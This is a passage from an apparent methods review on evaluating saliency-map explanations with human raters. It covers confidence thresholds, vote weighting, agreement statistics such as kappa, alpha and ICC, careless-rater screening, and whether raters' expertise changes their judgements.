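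Saliency maps can also raise accuracy without raising confidence. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 new pictures, after studying 12 examples for each picture. Those who saw saliency maps for the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. Confidence was similar in all groups, with a median of "slightly confident". The published analysis compares confidence between groups rather than between right and wrong answers, so it does not show how discarding low-confidence answers would have changed the results.

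A confidence rating for the whole session is even less useful. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explained classifiers with a scorecard that awards points when certain coloured parts cover enough of the picture. Thirty people studied solved examples for three classifiers, then predicted the yes-or-no answers for 24 photographs and were right 60.4% of the time. The overall confidence they reported at the end was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A study this small could miss a moderate relation, but these data don't support excluding the least confident participants.

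Confidence can also mislead researchers when they compare explanation methods. In the black border study, the raters who saw Integrated Gradients maps were the most confident group but did no better than chance. Using the same confidence threshold for all five methods would probably have kept an especially large share of that group's answers.

### Evidence from other judgements

People also have trouble knowing when to trust a language model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) asked participants how likely a model's answers were to be correct. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants had more confidence in the correct one only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

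Experienced professionals are not necessarily more confident when they are right, either. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked journal editors and editorial board members to rate the quality of research ideas on a four-step scale. A rating counted as right if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the idea. Across 384 ratings by 48 experts, average confidence was 3.58 out of 5 for right answers and 3.46 for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among 174 junior researchers, the gap was 0.18 points. It was statistically detectable with 2,530 ratings, but the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.095. Gong, Li and Zhou used confidence "as a diagnostic, not as a filtering rule", which seems right for such a weak correlation.

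They excluded junior raters who averaged less than a minute per idea. Accuracy was 25.3% with fast responding and 31.7% without it, and blind guessing would give 25%. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that response time may be a better sign of guessing than self-reported confidence.

The best result for confidence comes from *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark of machine learning experiments in which one of two designs contains a deliberate flaw. Validators chose the design they preferred before learning which one had the flaw, and then judged whether the test item was valid. For 168 items they had also reported their confidence in the first choice:

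| Confidence in the first choice | Items | Later judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 90% |
| Medium | 55 | 69% |
| Low | 13 | 46% |

Keeping only the high-confidence items would retain 60% of the items and raise the valid share from about 80% to 90%. But validity here means that the same validators later approved the item, not that it met an independent standard. Validators who felt sure at first may have been more inclined to approve the item later, and doubtful items may have caused both the low confidence and the low approval.

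### Confidence follows the majority

According to the psychologist Asher Koriat, confidence tracks correctness in some tasks and not in others because people tend to be surest of the answers that most other people would also give. Confident answers are therefore mostly right when most people are right about a question, but when most people are wrong, those who give the wrong answer are typically surer than those who give the right one.

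In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired the answers of people who had never met and always took the one given with more confidence. This beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, the answer given with less confidence was the better choice.

Discarding low-confidence answers can strengthen a shared mistake. Suppose a network recognises a horse by a source tag in the image, but the saliency map highlights the horse. The prediction is problematic, yet seven of ten raters call it acceptable, five of them with high confidence. The other three call it problematic, only one with high confidence. After filtering, five of the six remaining answers are wrong, so the share of wrong answers rises from 70% to 83%.

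Shared mistakes are likely when people judge classifiers, because raters have the same habits and see the same maps. In the cat and horse study, participants predicted 79.4% of the network's successes but fewer than half of its failures. They expected it to succeed in 67.3% of cases, but it succeeded in 42.9%. In the AtomEx study, the scorecard gave the wrong answer for three of the 24 photographs, and participants followed it 70% of the time. Both studies include items that a majority got wrong, but neither paper reports how confident people were about each picture, so the results can't be used to test Koriat's account.

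In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators for AI agents, three people judged 150 pairs and marked each judgement as a guess, a leaning or certain. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.545 for the 41 pairs where all three were certain and about half that, 0.270, for the other 109. Discarding those 109 would leave only 27% of the pairs, and the higher agreement on them would not show that the verdicts were more often correct.

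Small studies do not always show a relation between confidence and agreement. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three crowd workers which of two generated images conveyed a more negative mood. In comparisons between two image generators, average confidence was 4.18 out of 5 when a worker sided with the majority and 3.86 otherwise. Only 14 answers went against the majority, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Tian and colleagues conclude that if confidence is unrelated to agreement, it has little value as a weight.

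### Lost items and lost raters

The percentage of answers kept can hide a much greater loss of ambiguous items. The 100 answers in the first example might come from five raters who each judged 12 clear and 8 ambiguous items. The filter keeps five in six answers about clear items and one in four about ambiguous ones. If a majority verdict needs at least three remaining answers, and each answer survives independently, about 96% of the clear items keep their verdict but only 10% of the ambiguous ones do. On average, fewer than one of the eight ambiguous items would remain, even though the filter keeps 60% of all answers.

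Losses on this scale happen in practice, whatever the reason for discarding answers. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far AI systems defer to users' opinions, collected 3,082 ratings of 200 items in one human study, about 15 per item. After screening, only 43 items still had four or more ratings. Lowering the minimum to three raised the number of usable items to 114. Gong and colleagues saw no benefit from screening their expert panel. The number of ideas with a clear majority fell from 89 to 68, and the majority's accuracy from 41.6% to 39.7%.

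Raters also use confidence scales differently, so a common threshold discards more answers from some raters than from others. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, one rater gave every item medium confidence, so any threshold would have kept or dropped all of that rater's answers. Tian's three workers had average confidence ratings of about 4.5, 4.3 and 3.5, so a threshold of 4 would probably have removed many more answers from the third worker than from the first.

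In that study, the loss of low-confidence answers would probably also have made one image generator's lead look larger. The first worker judged that generator's pictures more negative in 27 of 31 comparisons, while the other two did so in 19 and 20. Across all three workers, average confidence was higher when they chose this generator (4.30) than when they chose the other (3.70). Researchers can partly correct for differences between people by setting a threshold relative to each rater's own average, but this treats some of every rater's answers as unsure, even if the rater had good reason to be confident throughout.

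### Thresholds chosen after the results

A five-point confidence scale allows five thresholds, including the one that keeps every answer. If the minimum number of remaining answers per item can be one, two or three, there are 15 versions of the same result. A researcher who tries them all and reports the best will tend to find an improvement even if the confidence ratings are random.

Changing a rule late is not necessarily dishonest. The Pander Score researchers had an obvious practical reason and reported the change. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of novelty in mathematical proofs, also reports removing one of its four raters after calculating the results. That rater typically answered in about seven seconds, gave an explanation when asked, and agreed poorly with the others. Speed is a reason for exclusion that does not depend on the rater's answers, but poor agreement does depend on them,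 and removing a dissenter automatically raises agreement.

Some researchers filter by disagreement directly. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) collected people's ratings of explanation quality and removed every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25, leaving 718. This rule would remove an explanation rated 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1. It makes sense for building a data set with consistent labels, but in a study of how far people agree about problematic predictions, it would remove the cases where they disagree most.

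*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues against cleaning such ratings when the aim is to find out how people see explanations. Agreement on its three questions was low, between 0.30 and 0.42 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and the paper treats this noise as part of human assessment. The argument is convincing for ratings of usefulness or plausibility, where the study is measuring opinion, but weaker for questions with a right answer, such as whether a planted border affected the prediction, because a careless guess there is an error.

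The safest way to choose a confidence threshold is to use practice items with planted artefacts, check whether confident answers are right more often than less confident answers to the same item, and set the threshold before anyone rates the natural images. It might still not transfer to those images, since people who can tell when they have misjudged a planted black border may not notice when they have misjudged a hurdle in a natural image.

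### Weighting the votes

Weighting keeps every answer but counts the confident ones for more. Suppose five raters judge one prediction:

| Rater | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Problematic | 5 |
| B | Problematic | 4 |
| C | Acceptable | 3 |
| D | Acceptable | 3 |
| E | Acceptable | 2 |

"Acceptable" wins a simple majority vote, three to two. Discarding votes with confidence below 4 leaves two votes, both for "problematic", and discarding those below 3 leaves a tie. If each vote is weighted by its confidence rating, "problematic" wins nine to eight.

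Confidence ratings are arbitrary weights, because nothing guarantees that an answer rated 4 is worth twice as much as one rated 2. Voting theory supplies a better weight when raters err independently and are equally accurate on problematic and acceptable predictions. An answer that has probability $p$ of being right should count for

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer with a 90% chance of being right gets a weight of 2.20, one with a 69% chance gets 0.80, and one with a 50% chance gets zero. If the percentages from Tampered ML were chances of being right, medium-confidence answers would get a little over a third of the weight of high-confidence ones, and low-confidence answers would get almost none. Dropping only the low-confidence answers would therefore lose almost nothing, but dropping the medium-confidence ones as well would discard useful votes.

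To use the formula, researchers again need items with known answers, so that they can measure how often answers at each confidence level are right. The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. When raters tend to make the same mistakes, weighting has the same fault as filtering, but to a lesser degree. In Tian's study, weighting each vote by its confidence rating would raise the leading generator's share from 71% to 74%.

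### Letting raters abstain

A "cannot tell" option lets raters set their own confidence threshold for answering, but the researcher can't check whether their unsure answers would have been right or try a different threshold later. The researcher can do both if raters must give an answer and rate their confidence in it.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) handles abstentions carefully. An annotator checked the labels of pictures in public benchmarks and could answer "correct", "wrong" or "unclear". The researchers included 30 items with known answers. The annotator gave a definite answer on 29 of them, and 86% of those answers were right. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but called 29% of the wrong labels correct. The researchers used these error rates to correct the estimated share of wrong labels, with the same arithmetic that corrects for hits and false alarms.

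They also calculated bounds by counting every "unclear" answer first as correct and then as wrong. Researchers who filter by confidence can do the same with the answers they drop. In the example where raters flagged 26 of 100 predictions, filtering left 10 flags among 60 answers, or 17%. Counting none of the 40 dropped answers as flags gives a share of 10%, and counting all of them gives 50%. This range is wide, but it includes the original 26%, while the filtered figure looks more precise than the data justify.

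### Reporting every threshold

Researchers can avoid choosing a single confidence threshold by publishing the result at each one, which shows readers how much accuracy improves as more low-confidence answers are discarded. Gong and colleagues did this for their language models, though not for their human raters. Across eight fields, the models' accuracy was about 61% on all items and 94.6% on the tenth of items where their confidence was highest.

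Filtering by confidence is also useful when it doesn't change the result. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four models' answers with people's on a two-way choice, with ten people judging each item. Agreement between models and people was close to the 50% expected by chance. It stayed near chance for answers that people called "certain", and ranged from 45.3% to 54.5% on items where all ten people agreed, so unsure raters can't explain the poor match.

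An accuracy curve on its own would still not expose the problem in the first example. If a stricter threshold removed all the remaining ambiguous answers and 10 more clear ones, accuracy would rise again:

| Answers kept | Coverage | Accuracy | Share about clear items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 74% | 60% |
| 50 clear, 10 ambiguous | 60% | 83% | 83% |
| 40 clear | 40% | 90% | 100% |

Only the last column shows that the set of items changes as low-confidence answers are discarded. Without it, the accuracy column would look like evidence that raters know when they are right. Researchers can't sort natural images into clear and ambiguous items in advance, but they can report how many items remain at each threshold, how many answers each rater loses, and whether all the raters would have agreed on the remaining items anyway.

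## How consistent are the ratings, and how many raters are needed?

A judgment about a prediction is of little use if another group of raters would have reversed it. The simplest measure of consistency is *percentage agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the raters rarely agree about which predictions are problematic.

Suppose two raters each judge 100 correct predictions and flag 10 as problematic, but only 5 of the flagged predictions are the same:

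| | Rater B flags | Rater B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A accepts** | 5 | 85 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 predictions, but 85 of those are predictions that neither of them flagged. They agree on only 5 of the 15 predictions that at least one of them flagged. Two people who each flagged 10 predictions at random would also agree on most of the 100, because both would leave most of them unflagged.

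### Correcting for chance

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected if each rater flagged the same number of items but chose them at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, the raters would both flag an item by chance with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both accept it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so $P_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If each rater had flagged half the items and they still agreed on 90, $P_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

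Kappa depends on the share of problematic predictions in the sample as well as on the raters. If two raters each judge 80% of problematic predictions and 80% of sound ones correctly, and make their errors independently, they agree on 68% of items whatever the mix. But kappa is 0.36 when half the predictions are problematic and only 0.10 when one in twenty is. Balancing the sample therefore raises kappa, as well as the share of objections that are right.

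*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters by counting pairs. If $n$ raters judge item $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose answer $j$, the share of pairs that agree is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $P_o$. Chance agreement $P_e$ is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all ratings in the study. When five raters split three to two, $P_i$ is (6 + 2) / 20 = 0.4, so most pairs of raters can disagree on an item that has a majority verdict.

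*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the study. For categories, a disagreement counts as 1. For numerical scales, it usually counts as the squared difference, so a rating of 1 against a rating of 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. In the example with 100 predictions, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

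The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items. In the version known as ICC(2,1), the rest of the variation has two sources: some raters are harsher than others ($\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$), and raters differ about particular items or simply guess ($\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$):

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

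| Statistic | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters choosing between categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters choosing between categories, with the same number of answers for each item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, categories or scales, including studies where each rater sees only some items |
| ICC(2,1) | Numerical scales, where every rater scores every item |

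### One rater or the average of many

All these statistics describe how well individual raters agree. An average over several raters is more reliable, because some of their harshness and guesswork cancels out. If a single rater has reliability $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Solving for $k$ gives the number of raters needed to reach a target $R$:

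$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of low agreement between raters. The study tested a system that uses stored descriptions, called Manifestation Units, to answer questions about the parts of a neural network in ordinary language. Nine people scored its answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as usefulness and trustworthiness, and ICC(2,1) averaged 0.066. At that level, a researcher would need to average the scores of 57 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 (0.8 × 0.934 / (0.066 × 0.2) = 56.6).

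| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.066 | 57 | 128 |
| 0.10 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 |

The formula assumes that the added raters are like the existing ones and judge independently. A reliability of 0.8 means that the averages from two such panels would correlate at about 0.8.

Reliability also limits how strongly a metric can correlate with the ratings. Even a metric that perfectly matched the ratings of an infinitely large panel would correlate with a real panel's averages at only about $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the reliability of those averages. The nine-rater averages in the study by Chouman and colleagues had a reliability of 0.377, so the best possible metric would reach about 0.61. *OpenVAM* reports that its automatic score for explanations correlates well with human ratings, which suggests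 that those ratings were reasonably reliable on average but doesn't show how closely individual raters agreed.

The number of raters a study needs depends on its purpose. To label each prediction, a researcher needs a reliable average rating for every one. To estimate what share of predictions people find problematic, one or two ratings per prediction can be enough, because errors on single predictions cancel out over hundreds of them. A rater's general strictness does not cancel out, however many predictions that rater judges, so it is better to spread the predictions over many raters than to give them all to the same few.

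### Why published values range from zero to 0.8

Gao's three raters answered two narrow yes-or-no questions, and their kappa of 0.75 to 0.8 is at the high end. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, people chose between two labels for artificial pictures, and two participants who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time on average. That is a kappa of roughly 0.63 if they chose the two labels about equally often.

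Ratings of explanations are often far less consistent. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people to rate explanations of film recommendations. A language model had written the explanations from different amounts of information about the user and the recommender. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements, such as that they were satisfied with the explanation. About 17 people rated each explanation, and alpha ranged from 0.043 to 0.111 depending on the information the model had received. In Chouman and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.021 for a system explaining an image generator and −0.009 for one explaining an image classifier. A common convention requires an alpha of at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions.

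Agreement depends in large part on what raters are asked. Two of the researchers in the recommender study also checked 180 explanations for four kinds of content, such as whether the text used the person's viewing history, and they agreed perfectly. Whether a text mentions viewing history is a factual question, unlike satisfaction, which depends on the reader.

Personal taste can't be the whole reason, though. Participants agreed slightly more about whether an explanation made them want to watch the film than about whether it would help them notice wrong recommendations. The second question sounds less personal but is harder to answer from a short text. "Is this prediction problematic?" has a similar weakness, because it leaves raters to decide what counts as a problem.

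The choice of items also affects consistency, because raters have little to agree on if all the explanations are about equally good. In the study by Chouman and colleagues, average scores were close to 4 on nearly every quality. An ICC of 0.066 implies that the real differences between items were only about a quarter as large as the scatter among ratings of the same item. The same raters might have looked much more consistent if the set had included some terrible answers.

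### Do raters merely use the scale differently?

Chouman and colleagues blame their low values on differences in how people use the scale. They argue that experts and beginners largely agreed, except that experts scored the answers about half a point lower on average. Two raters' scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time for the first system and 76% for the second. The researchers also say that raters agreed about which qualities were strongest and weakest.

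The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. For the first system, two raters gave the same score 32% of the time, scores one point apart 46% of the time, and scores at least two points apart 22% of the time. The average squared difference was therefore at least 0.46 × 1 + 0.22 × 4, or about 1.3. If the nine raters were split evenly between beginners, intermediates and experts, the gaps between the groups' average scores account for only about 0.1 of that. For the second system, they account for about 0.17 out of at least 1.4. Removing the gaps would raise the ICC to about 0.07 for both systems, from 0.066 for the first and 0.060 for the second. Expertise therefore explains very little of the disagreement, though individual raters may have been harsh or generous for other reasons, which this test can't rule out.

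Agreement within one point is weak evidence of consistency when most scores are high. Suppose two people ignore the answers and score at random, giving a 5 to 35% of items, a 4 to 38%, a 3 to 20% and a 2 to 7%. Their average score would be 4.01, and they would match exactly 31% of the time and be within one point of each other 76% of the time. These figures are almost the same as the published ones.

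Rankings are a better test of consistency, because a harsh rater and a generous one can still put things in the same order. Chouman and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.260 for the first system and 0.083 for the second, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Nine raters who ranked at random would average 1/9, or about 0.11, so the raters showed any sign of a shared order only for the first system. They were also ranking the seven qualities, so their rankings could not show whether they agreed about which answers were better.

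Wardatzky and colleagues compared how people ranked the explanations using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people rank everything in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 on average for random rankings. The average over pairs of participants was between 0.077 and 0.240. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.24 means that two people put a pair of explanations in the same order 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two participants had only about three explanations in common on average, so any single tau is very noisy. But the low averages suggest that differences in how people used the rating scale were not the main reason for the low alpha.

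### Repeated items and careless answers

Some disagreement comes from people who don't read the items. Suppose one in ten raters answers at random but flags as many items as everyone else. Then 81% of pairs contain no careless rater and the other pairs agree only by chance, so a kappa of 0.80 falls to 0.65. Carelessness alone can hardly explain the lowest published values, because about two thirds of the raters would have to answer at random to bring a kappa of 0.8 down to 0.1.

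*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used four signs of careless work. Each participant judged 168 pictures, then saw 30 of them again at the end of the session. The researchers looked for:

- different answers to the same picture on its second appearance
- errors on five *attention checks*, which were ordinary photographs with an obvious right answer
- answers in under one second
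- runs of more than five identical answers

They calibrated the rule in a pilot study and then applied it unchanged to the main group, which excluded 4 of 64 people.

In the recommender study, 18 of 234 participants failed at least one attention check. Alpha stayed low after the researchers excluded them, so the remaining participants probably read the explanations and still disagreed. But an attention check can't detect whether someone has misunderstood the question.

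Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, set minimum completion times before collecting their data. People predicted which of two labels a classifier had given to each of 89 photographs, and some also saw saliency maps. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes without maps or under five minutes with them, or about 2 and 3.4 seconds per photograph. This removed 9 of 50 people in the group without maps and 13 of 59 in the group with them. The longer minimum is sensible because looking at a map as well as a photograph takes more time.

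In a second experiment, other participants outlined the parts of each picture that mattered for a label. The researchers excluded people whose drawings differed from the average by more than a set limit, recalculated the average, and repeated this until nobody exceeded the limit. They dropped 95 of the 160 people who had outlined the object named by the true label, but only 8 of the 80 who had marked the regions they thought the classifier had used to reach another label. The researchers reasoned that attentive people mark the same regions, which is plausible when the task is to outline a toaster. But the rule itself makes the remaining drawings more alike. In a study of problematic predictions, it could exclude everyone who thinks a hurdle is fair evidence for a horse.

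### Five raters and their records

*Plausible Is Not Proven* shows how hard it can be to identify a poor rater. Five people looked at 300 regions where a model had misjudged depth and chose the main cause, such as a thin object, a reflective surface or a boundary between objects. They read a written guideline and practised on 20 items with feedback. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who matched the reference answers on fewer than 40% of the practice items, and they published each rater's record:

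| Rater | Background | Matched practice answers | Median time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Author | 50% | Unknown |
| R2 | Author | 55% | 8.2 seconds |
| R3 | Author | 65% | 10.7 seconds |
| R4 | Outside the project | 65% | 4.3 seconds |
| R5 | Outside the project | 80% | 4.0 seconds |

The fastest rater had the best practice score. A minimum of five seconds per item would have removed both outside raters, whose practice scores were at least as high as any author's. R1's recorded median was 0.2 seconds only because R1 later reviewed the answers and saved them all again, so an automatic minimum would have excluded R1 because of that review.

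Alpha was 0.32 for all five raters, 0.19 for the three raters who were authors, and 0.48 for R3, R4 and R5. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.4 before rating began, so agreement was too low among all five raters but high enough among R3, R4 and R5. They chose those three for their consistency after seeing the first results, from ten possible groups of three. They were right to treat the figure for all five as the main result.

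The raters most often disagreed about whether the cause was a thin object or a boundary. Most of the failed regions were thin bands along edges, whatever had caused the error, so two attentive raters could label the same chair leg differently. A guideline on which label takes priority might have solved this, but more careful raters would not have.

### Noise or a different standard?

Showing raters some items twice can help separate disagreement caused by carelessness from real differences of opinion. Suppose each rater has a settled view of every prediction but gives the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time. A rater's two answers to the same item match when both are intended or both are mistakes, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two raters with the same views would also agree 82% of the time.

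If two raters actually agree on only 66% of items, mistakes can't explain the gap. Let $d$ be the share of items on which they hold opposite views. They agree on those items only when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens 18% of the time:

$$0.82\,(1-d) + 0.18\,d = 0.66$$

This gives $d = 0.25$, so they hold opposite views on a quarter of the predictions. The estimate is rough because people may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Placing the repeats far apart reduces this problem.

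Recruiting more raters averages out their mistakes but not the differences in their standards. If 60% of people think a hurdle is a fair reason to answer "horse", a panel of a hundred will split about 60 to 40. A second panel will very likely reach the same majority verdict, even though four people in ten would reject it. The researcher should report the split, or state in the instructions whether context such as a hurdle counts as a fair reason.

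Raters' written reasons can show which kind of disagreement they have. If one rater writes "the red area is on the fence" and another writes "horses often jump fences", they have seen the same thing but apply different standards. If the second rater instead writes that the red area is on the horse's legs, they disagree about what the map marks, and a clearer map might settle it.

### Agreement does not show that raters are right

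In the example with 10% mistakes, raters agree 82% of the time whether their settled views are all correct or all wrong. No agreement statistic can distinguish these two cases, because none uses the right answers.

Raters who judge saliency maps can easily share a wrong view, as workers in the planted-caption experiment did when they saw the same misleading maps. In the recommender study, one group of participants rated explanations that the language model had written without any information about the user's taste or how the recommender worked. The model had made up the user's preferences, so these explanations could not be factually correct. They received the highest average rating of the five kinds in the study, 3.63 out of 5. Agreement was also highest for these explanations, but it was very low, with an alpha of 0.111.

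Low agreement is more informative about accuracy if the question has a right answer. When two raters answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong. If they agree on 66% of items, one of them is wrong on each of the other 34%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 83%. For the two raters who agreed on 90 of 100 predictions, the limit is 95% overall but only 67% on the 15 predictions that at least one of them flagged.

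## Does it matter whether raters are students, crowd workers or experts?

A whole panel can be wrong because all its members lack the same piece of knowledge. Judging a saliency map takes three kinds:

- knowledge of the objects pictured, such as which markings separate two species of bird
- knowledge of machine learning, such as the fact that a network can learn any cue that goes with a label in its training pictures
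- knowledge of how to read a heatmap, such as what the colours mean and how coarse the map is

A person can have one kind without the others. A radiologist knows lungs but may never have seen a Grad-CAM map, and a machine learning student who looks at such maps every day may not know what pneumonia looks like. Which kind matters depends on the question:

| Question about a correct prediction | Knowledge it mainly requires |
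|---|---|
| Does the map mark the horse or the source tag? | How to read a heatmap |
| Is the marked region part of a horse? | Everyday knowledge of objects |
| Does the marked part separate this tern from similar species? | Specialist knowledge of birds |
| Is the marked patch of lung a sign of pneumonia? | Medical training |
| Would a classifier that relies on this region fail on new pictures? | Machine learning, and where the pictures come from |

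### Everyday objects, birds and X-rays

Most adults know what belongs to a horse, so untrained raters are at little disadvantage with everyday objects, but birds are harder. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) asked people about explanations for a bird identification app, and one participant remarked, "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." If a saliency map marks a tern's feet, a rater who asks only whether the region is part of the bird will accept it, while a birdwatcher will wonder what the classifier could have learned from them.

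People who don't know birds may not notice a wrong label. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the species participants most often confused. Seventeen users accepted one classifier's label of "common tern" for a Forster's tern, and 21 accepted another's label of "western gull" for a California gull. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) therefore recruited experts in ornithology and birdwatching to judge whether explanations emphasised the attributes that distinguish two species.

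Non-specialists may also learn from the explanation they are supposed to judge. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), experts compared explanations with what they already knew, while people without that background treated the explanations as a source of knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how tern species differ could see the feet marked and conclude that feet are important. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people identified birds with AI support. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, most of all for non-experts.

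In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) had 96 people judge a classifier of handwritten digits, using either familiar digits or those of Kannada, a language of southern India. The explanations showed similar examples rather than saliency maps. Response times and ratings of correctness and helpfulness differed markedly between the two scripts, so results from familiar objects may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

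Untrained raters can catch some faults in medical images, but they would probably miss anatomical mistakes. If a saliency map marks the metal token on a chest X-ray, anyone can see that the token is not part of a lung. But an untrained rater can't tell whether a marked patch of lung indicates pneumonia or something else.

### Direct comparisons

The available comparisons between groups of raters use related tasks, not judgments of whether a correct prediction is problematic. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, recruited 49 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and 41 college students. For each of 60 ImageNet pictures, participants saw nine versions of one Grad-CAM map, drawn with different display settings, and selected all those that faithfully captured an outlined object.

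The students' and Prolific workers' answers did not differ significantly. But the groups were similar, because the Prolific workers had to be at least 22 and have a degree. The researchers had also removed pictures of things that people might not recognise. The result therefore gives some support for replacing students with educated crowd workers when the objects are familiar, but not when they are unfamiliar, such as terns.

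How the researchers drew the maps did affect the answers. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that showed each area as either marked or unmarked. When the overlap between map and object rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, people accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heatmaps and 0.9 more of the contour drawings, but only 0.4 more of the masks. Participants could apparently discount faint areas on a heatmap, but a mask has no faint areas. They were also more willing to accept maps that extended past the object's edge than maps that covered too little of the object.

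Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared 10 people who knew convolutional networks with 13 who did not. Participants looked at either photographs that strongly activated one of a network's feature maps or synthetic images generated to do so, then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate that feature map.

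In an experiment with 23 people, experts and lay people did not perform significantly differently (p = .44; if the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 44% of the time). But an experiment this small would detect even a conventionally large difference, 0.8 standard deviations, less than half the time, so whether expertise matters remains unknown. Participants also didn't have to judge what a network ought to use. Both groups did much better with photographs than with synthetic images, so the choice of explanation clearly mattered.

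A larger comparison comes from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, which introduced a method that splits what a classifier has learned about a label into visual concepts. For "chain saw", these include the engine and the blade, but also vegetation and a human head. The method can divide a concept further into sub-concepts. The researchers tested both with 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people, all unpaid volunteers:

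| Task | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one crop out of five that belongs to a different concept | 70.2% right | 61.1% right |
| The same task with sub-concepts | 74.8% right | 67.0% right |
| Say whether a crop fits better with the concept or the sub-concept | 76.1% chose the sub-concept | 75.0% chose the sub-concept |

Experts were 8 to 9 percentage points better than lay people at finding the odd one out, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The gap may be partly chance, because the published significance tests compare concepts with sub-concepts rather than experts with lay people. The groups' results were almost identical on the question of fit, which asks for a preference. So two groups can give the same verdicts on average and still differ in how well they see what an explanation contains.

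The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports evidence that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do. Novices are also more prone to illusory satisfaction, the feeling of having understood an explanation when they haven't. So a novice's high rating of a saliency map is weak evidence that they read it properly.

### Knowledge of art history

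*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* found no statistically significant effect of expertise on how participants ranked saliency methods, although people with basic knowledge liked one method best and the others slightly preferred another. Of the participants who stated their expertise, 62.5% had basic knowledge, 22% had intermediate knowledge, and the rest called themselves advanced or expert. The study had only 33 participants, and the percentages imply that about 12 were above the basic level, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

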